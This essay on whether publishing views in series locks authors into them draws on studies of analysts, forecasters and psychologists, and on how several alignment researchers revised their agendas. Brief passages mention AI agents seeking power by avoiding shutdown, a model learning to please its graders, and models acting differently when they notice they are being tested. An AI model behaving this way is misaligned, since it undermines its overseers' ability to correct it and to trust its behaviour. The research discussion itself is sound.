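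Outside rewards could also make analysts stubborn, if clients admire conviction. Beshears and Milkman tested this using the "All-America" awards, which *Institutional Investor* magazine gives based on client reviews. Winners tend to be paid more. Analysts who more often stuck to wrong, out-of-line forecasts were less likely to win. For a typical analyst without a previous award, the chance of at least a runner-up place was 4.0%, and one standard deviation more stubbornness reduced it by 0.3 percentage points. The penalty was about the same when the stubborn forecast later proved better than a more responsive one would have been.

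Stubbornness was also similar before and after a US investigation in 2002 and 2003 that led firms to stop paying analysts out of investment-banking fees. If that pay had caused the stubbornness, we would expect analysts to have become less stubborn. But awards are only one kind of reward, and Beshears and Milkman call this part of their work exploratory. An analyst might also wrongly believe that clients reward conviction.

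The effort of rewriting is an unlikely explanation, because everyone in the sample published a new yearly forecast after the report, and an analyst who had already decided to change the number could change it by five cents as easily as by two. The sample excluded analysts who published nothing new, and some of them may have been the most stubborn.

Consistency pressure remains a plausible cause, but not the only one. Analysts may trust their private information too much, stay too close to any number they start from, or pay too little attention to the report. Any of these could happen even if nobody else had seen the forecast. The study had no comparison group of analysts who kept their forecasts private, so we can't tell from it how much of the stubbornness came from publishing.

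Beshears and Milkman's study is still some of the best evidence that lock-in occurs among professionals with frequent feedback and a strong interest in being right. It gives less support to the idea that lock-in grows with each publication, because they measured how far an analyst's forecast was from the consensus, not how many times she had defended it. They found no significant relationship between years of experience and stubbornness, which counts somewhat against Prendergast and Stole's model, in which managers become more reluctant to reverse themselves as their careers go on. But an experienced analyst may have only just begun to cover a company, so her years in the job are a poor measure of her commitment to any one view.

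### Forecasters who keep changing their numbers

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, found that the people who changed their forecasts most often were among the most accurate. This suggests that not every statement hardens a person's view. If it did, people who make many forecasts about the same event should become worse at using new information.

One study examined a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for world events, such as whether a president would leave office by a certain date, and could change them until the question closed. The main analysis covered 481 questions and 515 forecasters, each of whom had changed a forecast on at least ten questions.

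The tournament used the Brier score, which penalises confident mistakes especially heavily. For a yes-or-no question it is

*2 × (1 − p)²*

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Someone who gave it 80% scores 0.08, someone who gave it 50% scores 0.5, and someone who gave it no chance at all scores 2.

Atanasov and colleagues randomly split each person's questions into two halves and measured habits on one half and accuracy on the other. This kept them from explaining people's accuracy by what they did on the same questions. The table gives the scores their model predicts for an untrained forecaster who is low or high on one habit and average on the other two. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who is average on all three would score 0.36.

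| Habit | Score if low | Score if high |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different forecasts per question (1.1 or 2.8) | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Average size of a change (10 or 31 percentage points) | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Share of forecasts that repeat the previous number (1% or 37%) | 0.35 | 0.37 |

People who often changed their forecasts were no more accurate than others at first, but they gained an advantage over time, and it was largest in their final forecasts. Stating a probability evidently did not stop them from learning, even though each change replaced a number they had already submitted.

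This is good evidence against the claim that every statement hardens a view, but weaker evidence against a milder effect. The researchers counted changes, so a person whose opinion had hardened would have made few changes and been in the less accurate group. To measure the effect of making a statement, a tournament would have to require some randomly chosen people to submit forecasts more often than others, and show everyone the same news.

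The result for repeated numbers is closer to what we would expect from consistency pressure. Forecasters who re-entered the same forecast, which took a little effort, tended to be slightly less accurate. They may have been defending their first answer, or they may have missed the relevant news.

Forecasters who made small changes were more accurate for a different reason. Their first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. This supports justified confidence as an explanation for small revisions, and is another reason not to treat them as a sign of lock-in.

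Atanasov and colleagues also calculated how scores would have differed if everyone had changed their forecasts by more or less. About 65% of forecasters would have scored better with larger changes, which suggests that people responded slightly too little to news. But making all the changes 20 to 30% larger would have improved the average final score by only 0.3%. The average forecaster made just one change per question, and the calculation only resizes changes that people made, so it leaves out cases where someone ignored a piece of news altogether.

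The tournament also included a randomised experiment in which about half of the forecasters had to complete an hour of training. It taught them to start with how often similar events had happened and to combine several sources. Trained forecasters were more accurate, and their changes were 12% smaller on average. Simply telling people to make smaller changes would probably not have helped, since shrinking everyone's changes in the calculation made scores worse.

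Several features of the tournament made it easy for people to change their minds. These forecasters could not see one another's predictions, so they had little public image to protect. They received gift certificates for taking part, regardless of their accuracy, and the most accurate appeared on a leaderboard. They could revise a forecast by entering a new number. Half of the questions closed within about 81 days. Because so little discouraged revision, we can't tell from the tournament whether privacy, scoring or ease of correction mattered most.

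Ruth could copy some of this by keeping a dated estimate of how likely her premise is to be true at the top of the series. She could change the number in a minute, so readers could see her confidence fall before she had corrected the later posts.

### Scientists who doubt their own findings

Scientists rarely publish probabilities, and a paper usually stays in the literature as it first appeared. In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney posted a statement that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had helped to report. Her statement inspired the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues (2021) describe in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*. The project invited psychologists to explain publicly why they had lost confidence in one of their own findings, and surveyed scientists anonymously.

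Of the 316 people who completed the survey, 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and another 14% were unsure whether they had. Those who had lost confidence described the case for which they felt most responsible. Only 17% of these cases, roughly 24 of about 140, were on the public record. Researchers who had spoken up mostly did so in a later paper, a conference talk or a social media post, with no direct link to the original article.

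The people who had kept quiet could give several reasons:

| Reason for not making the doubt public | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
| It might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| There was no suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| They were uncertain how best to communicate it | 25% |
| They worried about how others would see it | 24% |

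The survey circulated on social media and mailing lists, some of them popular with people interested in research methods, so these percentages may not apply to scientists in general. Even so, they show that the lack of a published correction is poor evidence that a researcher still believes a paper's findings.

The survey provides much less evidence about how common lock-in is, because researchers who are locked in would report no loss of confidence, as would researchers whose findings are sound. It also didn't measure how long people took to develop their doubts, or how strong the evidence was by then.

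Outside rewards and concern for colleagues clearly explain some of the silence. The most common reason is harder to interpret. Waiting for more evidence can be sensible, but a researcher may demand far more certainty before publishing a doubt about her claim than she did before publishing the claim. That double standard would be a sign of consistency pressure, but the survey could have detected it only by asking how sure people were on each occasion. Rohrer and colleagues also point out that corrections take time away from new research, which resembles Ruth's problem of repairing later posts. The survey did not measure how much this mattered.

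The project received 13 public statements, all about errors the writers took responsibility for. In the survey, 38 respondents (about 12%) had a case that met the same conditions, so this small sample alone could have produced more statements than the project received from all of psychology. Some people may not have heard of the project, but Rohrer and colleagues suspect that many researchers admire public correction more than they practise it.

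Some of the statements describe quick responses to unwelcome news. A colleague told Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine about a problem with the statistical model in their study of make-up and testosterone. They looked into it for a couple of days, agreed that the key result was no longer significant, and immediately asked the journal to retract the paper. Julia Strand found that a timer in her experiment had been set wrongly, and published a corrected version. Both errors were specific and anyone could verify them, so they were probably harder to dispute than an objection to Ruth's premise would be.

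Richard Lucas's statement describes a bias that started before publication, so publishing can't have caused it. He and a co-author had excluded some participants from a study of extraverts for apparently misunderstanding the instructions. He still finds that explanation compelling, but he writes that they would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out as they wanted. Ruth might also have examined an unwelcome result more harshly than a welcome one before her first post, so finding that she does so after her eighth would not prove that the series was responsible.

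A correction may also fail to reach readers. In 2013 Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as Kaiser, were more likely to be managers. Uri Simonsohn reanalysed an expanded version of the data and found that the pattern disappeared when he compared names that were equally common. All three published the new result in 2014. In January 2018 a German national newspaper still reported the original finding as true. Its journalist corrected the article within a month, after somebody told her about the error. A note on the original paper might have prevented the mistake.

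Rohrer and colleagues think researchers may overestimate how much a public correction would damage their reputations, since other psychologists responded warmly to several recent ones. This evidence is encouraging but not conclusive, because researchers who expected a hostile response may have kept quiet.

### The cost of changing subject

A researcher who abandons an agenda may also have to start again in another area. In *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025), Hill and colleagues found that the further a researcher's new work departs from their earlier work, the less impact it tends to have.

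This penalty gives researchers an external reason to stay with their topic, even if they feel no need to be consistent. It may also reflect knowledge that doesn't transfer. If Ruth moved from studying honesty to an unfamiliar problem, she would know less about it than the specialists, and her existing readers might not follow her. Either would reduce the impact of her work, regardless of how she weighs evidence.

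A reviewer of an earlier version, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but raised other possible explanations for the pivot penalty, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields. Researchers also choose when to change direction, and some may do so because their earlier work has stalled. Those researchers might have had less impact afterward even if they had not changed direction.

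The penalty should matter less to Ruth if she drops her premise but keeps her subject. She could stop relying on the carry-over and use much of what she already knows to study why the larger model learned to please its graders. This would look like a bigger retreat if her programme were called "honesty that carries over" than if it were called "honest answers to questions nobody can check".

### Having to justify oneself to an audience

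In psychology, accountability means expecting to have to justify a judgement to other people. It could make Ruth more careful, because others may find her mistakes, or more defensive, because they may hold those mistakes against her. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large body of research and asked when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

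Who the audience is seems to matter. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which professional staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Being accountable could lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, or whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to.

Outside reward, or at least a wish for approval, explains this result better than consistency pressure does. Someone who wants to please an audience will defend her old view only while the audience likes it. The two motives are hard to separate in Ruth's case because her readers know her for her premise and many probably share it. We could tell them apart if most of her readers gave up the premise before she did, because a wish for approval would push her to abandon it, while consistency pressure would push her to keep defending it.

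It may also matter whether authors have to justify their results (outcome accountability) or how they reached their decisions (process accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter on evaluating employees, reviews experimental work emphasising the benefits of process accountability, but also points out blind spots in that research.

The tournament could score its forecasters on outcomes because its questions were eventually resolved. Ruth's final claim concerns answers that no human can check, so for now her readers mostly have to judge her process. They could ask whether she said in advance which test result would count against her, whether she ran or encouraged the test, and whether she changed her plans if the result went against her. If they asked only whether she still believed her third post, she would have more reason to defend it than to find out whether it was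 true.

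## Alignment agendas published in series and how their authors revised them

Alignment researchers who publish in series sometimes write about their mistakes, and their dated posts show when they changed course. Two of the five agendas below changed greatly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from its main tool, and Alex Turner stopped developing a theory of power-seeking AI. John Wentworth, Steven Byrnes and Vanessa Kosoy have kept their central aims. These are well-known agendas with unusually good records, so they are not a fair sample of the field.

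### A tool that failed a practical test

A language model's internal state is a long list of numbers that means nothing to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes this list as a mixture of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item will match a recognisable concept. In its first progress update, in 2024, Google DeepMind gave its interpretability team the main goals of building sparse autoencoders for larger models and doing more basic research on them.

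*EIS XIII*, an early critique published in May 2024 in response to similar work at Anthropic, objected that the research relied on hand-picked examples. Nobody had yet shown that autoencoders could compete with other methods for finding and fixing problems in models.

About ten months later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team reported a test of this kind. They reasoned that if autoencoders would ever help with ambitious tasks, they should already make something new possible. They built classifiers to detect users with harmful intentions and tested them on unfamiliar prompts, including new tricks for getting a model to misbehave. They expected a classifier that used only a few dictionary items to do best on these prompts, because it would have fewer chances to learn irrelevant patterns.

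The simplest method, a linear probe that classifies the raw numbers directly, performed best and was nearly perfect even on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using one dictionary item could not fit even the training examples. One using about 20 items did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones.

The DeepMind team then checked whether the comparison had been fair by retraining the autoencoders on conversations, which closed only about half of the gap. Like Richard Lucas with his study of extraverts, the team looked for a flaw after a disappointing result, but it accepted the result when retraining didn't close the whole gap.

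Smith and colleagues wrote that this experiment alone would not have changed their direction. They also cited negative results from other projects and a shortage of convincing successes. One of those projects, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), found that simple methods could match autoencoders on several tasks. It was not fully independent of DeepMind's test, because two of its five authors had worked on both.

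Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, disputed what the test measured, arguing that even an autoencoder that decomposed a model perfectly might not produce a better classifier. If he is right, the result should count for less. Suppose a good autoencoder would win such a test 80% of the time and a poor one 20%. A poor one is then four times as likely to lose, so after a loss, someone who was 60% confident in autoencoders should drop to 27%. If a good one would win only 30% of the time, and a poor one still 20%, the same person should drop only to 57%.

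Smith and colleagues had themselves become less sure of their reason for expecting autoencoders to win, but they didn't use that doubt to dismiss the result. One of them told Marks that several failures together had led to the change of view, and that the team disagreed about how much weight this failure deserved.

DeepMind also scaled back its interpretability agenda in stages. In March 2025 the interpretability team lowered the priority of basic research on autoencoders "for the moment" but said it was "not committing to giving up". That September, Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Neel Nanda, the team's leader, by saying that Nanda thought the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a move from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving concrete safety problems. Nanda (2025)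 presented the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

Each statement moved further from the original agenda than the one before, much like the steps in a foot-in-the-door sequence. Accumulating evidence against the agenda would produce the same pattern.

In the November post, Google DeepMind admitted "significant tactical errors" in its 2024 research. The team had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder reproduced a model's activations using few dictionary items. This measure improved, but nobody knew how much improvement would make the tool useful. The team now thinks it would have progressed much faster if it had used practical tests.

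Google DeepMind has not discarded autoencoders. In December 2025, it released them for every layer of models with up to 27 billion parameters (*Announcing Gemma Scope 2*). But the newest posts listed in its *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, from around June 2026, are about other subjects, such as how models behave when they realise that someone is testing them. Anthropic still studies autoencoders, and its researchers call them a valuable tool in *Circuits Updates* (2026). That doesn't show that Anthropic is locked in to them, since DeepMind's team also considers them useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

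The change required little rewriting because the experiments in DeepMind's earlier posts were still valid, and the team dropped only its expectations about where that work would lead. The team also argued that its skills carried over to the new problems, which should reduce any pivot penalty.

### Theorems that stayed true

Alex Turner worked on a mathematical theory of power-seeking from 2019 to 2022, while he was a doctoral student. Suppose an agent can either let itself be switched off or stay on and reach any one of three other outcomes. If we assign rewards to the four outcomes at random, staying on is the best choice three times out of four, because the highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of them. Turner proved much more general results of this kind, and his thesis contains 281 theorems. The first results covered agents that choose perfectly, and later ones covered many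 that don't.

In July 2022 he publicly said that he had misapplied them by treating reward as the agent's goal. Developers use reward to adjust a neural network during training, and the resulting network need not have reward as its goal. The proofs were still correct, but they revealed less about trained AI systems than he had believed. No new experiment prompted this change, so it is hard to date the contrary evidence or measure how slowly he responded to it.

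Turner had already written, in *Looking back on my alignment PhD* (2022), that he should have stopped working on power-seeking "way earlier". By his account, he kept to familiar problems with clear boundaries because "it felt good to knock out new theorems". He also worried about upvotes and leaving himself open to criticism. In 2019 a fellow researcher, Daniel Filan, recommended that he sketch how the whole alignment problem fitted together. Turner told himself he should read more papers first, and he recognised this as a rationalisation only in 2022.

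Turner also noticed that he became excited that spring about a new theory of how people and AI systems acquire values, and then grew pessimistic about several older approaches, although the theory gave him no specific objections to them. He suspected that he had not wanted to admit how little hope he had until he had another reason for hope. If he is right, an author may keep an agenda partly because she has nothing to replace it with, even without pressure to be consistent. The foot-in-the-door experiments have no equivalent to this. But Turner was enthusiastic about the new theory when he described his old work, which could have made the old work look worse.

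One commenter on *Looking back on my alignment PhD* thought Turner was too harsh about his theory. The commenter argued that other researchers might use it to design systems without power-seeking incentives, and that a formal paper was a good way to explain the danger to machine-learning researchers. Turner replied that he could not imagine anyone later crediting the solution of alignment to this work, but the commenter could. They agreed about the theorems but not about their value, so checking the proofs would not have settled whether Turner should stop.

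Turner added disclaimers to the first paper and edited the second rather than withdraw them. He has said that both changes reflect his later view of reward. In October 2024 he wrote that he sometimes fantasised about retracting the first paper to stop it misleading people, although he was still proud of the mathematics. Adding a disclaimer takes far less work than rebuilding a thesis, and it leaves the proofs available to anyone who can use them.

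Vanessa Kosoy's 2018 learning-theoretic agenda is also largely mathematical, and she has kept it. Kosoy explains in *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents* that a rigorous theory of agents would let researchers analyse threats from AI precisely and prove that an alignment method works under clearly stated assumptions. Such a proof would be especially valuable for systems too dangerous to test by trial and error.

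One part of the agenda, infra-Bayesianism, concerns how an agent should decide when none of its hypotheses fully describes the world. *Infra-Bayesianism*, a LessWrong index, lists posts on it from August 2020 onwards, including a "mostly critical" review and a modified version of one part of the theory that Marcus Ogren posted in April 2025. That month Kosoy announced *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, a paper that extends an existing theory of how well agents can learn. The extension gives slightly looser guarantees but revealed a close connection with Garrabrant induction, a separate theory of how to form beliefs about unproved mathematical claims.

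Connections like this are evidence that the mathematics is worth developing, but weaker evidence that it will apply to the AI systems people build. Turner criticized his own theorems on that second point. Researchers can therefore produce good mathematical results for years without testing whether they apply to real systems, which is the premise that matters most for safety.

Kosoy's career also depends on the agenda. She describes her doctoral research and her work for two research organisations as the same work. That may make her more productive, but she would also lose more by changing direction. We can't tell from these facts alone whether the prospect of that loss has affected her judgement.

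### Keeping the problem and changing the plan

John Wentworth has posted about his plan for alignment around the end of each year since 2021. He wants to understand abstraction well enough to read the concepts inside an AI, find one that would make a good goal, and redirect the AI towards it. His standard example of a natural abstraction is a gas in a box. Collisions between molecules soon erase nearly all the detail, so a person and a superintelligence would both have to predict the gas's later behaviour from a few quantities, such as its energy and volume. If many concepts are natural in this sense, people should be able to recognise them inside an AI.

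Wentworth changed his goal within a year. Commenters on *The Plan − 2022 Update* (Wentworth, 2022) discussed his move away from pointing an AI at human values. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (Wentworth, 2023), he explained that he looks for obstacles that many different plans would have to overcome, rather than trying to make any single plan happen. He thinks the most important obstacle is our poor understanding of abstraction.

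At the end of 2024, Wentworth wrote that a piece of mathematics called natural latents had basically solved his theory's problem with approximation. He thought it was time to move from theory to practice, which would ultimately mean building a product and getting feedback from users. A year later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025), he wrote that the plan had not changed much but that he was now mainly focused on finding the "next foothold" in the theory, and he did not mention the product.

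His case for continuing is that engineers succeed mostly where they already have a solid theory. Without one, there are too many possibilities for trial and error to work. He can check his mathematics against ordinary physical systems such as gases, so he can get feedback before advanced AI exists. And if advanced AI arrives soon and does much of the research, people will still need to understand the foundations to tell real progress from plausible nonsense.

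One commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* objected that concepts such as love and humour may depend on having a human kind of mind, so an AI might not form them naturally. The commenter also thought Wentworth was progressing too slowly by his own earlier estimates, because he was building a general theory from too few examples. In 2023, a reviewer had called his technical results oversold. Wentworth himself lists large gaps, such as that natural latents show which information matters but much less about how a mind would represent it.

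He works on an obstacle that many plans share, so his work can still be useful if any one of them fails. This is sensible if he has identified the obstacle correctly, but it also makes the agenda hard to refute. One piece of evidence against it would be if different networks trained on the same physical systems represented them in unrelated ways.

Wentworth and Google DeepMind's team disagree about how soon a good agenda should produce practical results. DeepMind is sceptical of long-term bets without clear milestones, while Wentworth thinks practical work usually fails when the theory is missing. DeepMind would count two years without an application heavily against an agenda, but Wentworth would count it only slightly. An observer who took Wentworth's persistence as a sign that he was locked in by his earlier commitments would be assuming DeepMind's view.

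Steven Byrnes has worked on the same threat since 2019. He expects that someone will eventually reproduce the human brain's learning algorithm, and fears that the resulting AI will turn against people unless researchers invent a way to prevent it. *“Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” series just finished* (Byrnes, 2022) summarised his 15-post series, in which he argued that scientists already know enough about the brain to say useful things about such an AI, and that building one would be much easier than understanding the brain completely.

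Byrnes's review of 2025, *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025), gives two reasons for studying this threat when most of his colleagues study language models. First, nobody knows which kind of algorithm will lead to human-level AI, so the field should prepare for several, and far fewer people are preparing for this one. Second, he guesses that language models will stop improving before they reach that level, though he acknowledges they had not stopped yet.

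They have kept improving during 2026, which is some evidence against his guess but doesn't affect his first reason much. A researcher who thought brain-like AI had only a 20% chance of coming first could still reasonably work on it if almost nobody else did.

Byrnes has become openly doubtful about the two solutions he has had in mind since at least 2022. One is to give the AI particular desires, and the other is to build something like human social instincts into its reward system. He now thinks both have "severe issues, which might or might not be solvable at all". The desires might not survive as the AI keeps learning. Human instincts might lead to decent behaviour only in someone who thinks at human speed and lives among people of similar power. In 2026 he plans to make progress on either solving the problem or proving that it has no solution.

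Ruth would be in a similar position if she dropped her premise but kept her subject. Readers who asked only whether she had abandoned her agenda would miss the change.

### How long the revisions took

| Agenda | Began | Main revision | Latest position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepMind's team on sparse autoencoders | Main goal by 2024 | Lower priority in March 2025, broader change that November | Still releases the tool, but its mid-2026 posts are mostly about other subjects |
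| Turner on power-seeking | 2019 | Stopped in 2022, later added disclaimers | Stands by the proofs but not by how he applied them |
| Wentworth on natural abstraction | First yearly plan in 2021 | New goal for the AI in 2022, new immediate focus in 2025 | Keeps the main plan |
| Byrnes on brain-like AI | 2019, series in 2022 | Serious doubts about both solutions by 2025, whole series revised in January 2026 | Keeps the threat model |
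| Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda | 2018 | Extensions of the theory, with the aim unchanged | Still developing it in 2025 |

DeepMind's agenda changed fastest and was also the youngest, as we would expect if lock-in grew with each post. But its team could also run a decisive comparison on existing models, which Wentworth and Kosoy can't easily do, and had many members who could disagree with one another. Five cases are too few to separate these explanations.

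There is no comparison group, so nobody knows how soon Turner would have changed his mind if he had studied the same mathematics without publishing it. He might have taken longer, since publishing brought him critics as well as an audience.

Public reversals are also much easier to find than private doubts. If alignment researchers disclosed their changes of mind as rarely as the scientists in the loss-of-confidence survey, who had made only 17% of theirs public, there would be about five unannounced changes for each one we could read about. Some authors stop posting, and readers can't tell whether they lost faith, ran out of money or found a better job. The researchers described here like writing about their mistakes, so their examples probably make revision look more common and more orderly than it is.

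### Devices for keeping revision possible

Yearly updates give authors a regular occasion to reconsider, and readers can compare each update with the last. Byrnes keeps a list of what he learns during the year, and ends his review by inviting anyone who thinks he should spend 2026 differently to say why. But the author decides what an update covers. Only a reader who remembered Wentworth's 2024 plan would notice that the update a year later didn't mention the product. Authors could fix this by starting each update with last year's plans and what happened to each one.

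Byrnes has also shown that one person can revise a long series. For *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (Byrnes, 2026), he went through all 15 posts, 18 months after his previous major edits, and published highlights from the list of changes. He rewrote his discussion of why AI systems might seek power and added a reply to people who think that language models have solved the problem of AI exploiting loopholes in its instructions. The main argument stayed the same. Several additions answer critics, so the revision shows that he maintains the series, but not necessarily that he has become more willing to give up its premises.

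Turner keeps a public list of his mistakes and has put numbers on some of his expectations. In 2022 he thought the new theory of values had about a 5% chance of being a fairly short path to solving alignment, and he decided to promote it anyway, expecting to look a little silly. Stating a low probability lets an author publish an idea early without implying that they believe it.

In January 2023 he made a more confident forecast about steering vectors, sets of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. He gave them a 60% chance of becoming important for language models, and they did become popular. He also came to believe that they could make models more truthful in general. Early tests at DeepMind were encouraging, but simple prompts then worked better on a newer model, and the project ended.

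Turner's January 2025 account of that moment is the most direct description of consistency pressure in any of these cases. He felt himself straining against the result, and when he asked himself what hurt most, he realised it was losing a bet. He made himself say that he had been wrong and that a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, had been more right, and he found everything easier after that. The bet made the failure harder to explain away, but it also gave him another reason to resist the result.

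Predictions can restrain critics too. *EIS XIII* scored a paper from Anthropic against the critic's advance estimates of how likely it was to include various results. A result with probability *p* added 1 − *p* points if it appeared and subtracted *p* points if it didn't, so the total equals the number of results that appeared minus the number the critic expected. The paper scored −0.74, about three quarters of one result below expectations. Readers can see that this was only a mild disappointment because the critic had committed to numbers beforehand.

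DeepMind's team relies more on rules about when to stop. It recommends exploring an idea for a fixed period, then looking for a practical task that would show whether the researchers have learned anything. The team aims for two weeks in its own work, but thinks the best length varies. Researchers who find no such task may extend the period once. The team also states which of its beliefs its approach depends on, so that a reader who rejects one can see how that affects the approach. It would return to autoencoders if there were a particularly important and tractable research direction or significant progress on the tool's main problems, but these conditions are much vaguer and could justify almost any decision.

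Google DeepMind writes that it would have struggled to reach a confident conclusion about autoencoders without practical tasks, which is some evidence for using them. Jack Lindsey, who leads a team at Anthropic, finds such tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. On one project he supervised, researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found something interesting. A strict time limit could have ended that project too soon, and would probably have ended Wentworth's agenda in its first year.

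Criticism is most useful before publication, when a correction requires no public reversal. A colleague, Seth Herd, found a critical mistake in a draft of two of Byrnes's 2025 posts, and Byrnes completely rethought and rewrote them. An objection after publication might have persuaded him just as quickly, but he would also have had to correct anything built on the posts.

LessWrong's annual review adds criticism much later, when readers may know whether newer work has supported a post. Users nominate posts that are at least about a year old, review them and vote on which have held up best. But a post can get few reviews. *Natural abstraction*, another LessWrong index, shows 37 comments but only one review for Wentworth's 2022 update, and a 2021 post by Kosoy on infra-Bayesianism also has only one.

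Nearly all the evidence for these devices comes from people who chose to use them, and they may already have been unusually willing to change their minds. LessWrong could test one device with little effort by inviting a random half of the writers whose series are a year old to write an update, and counting the corrections each half publishes over the next few months.
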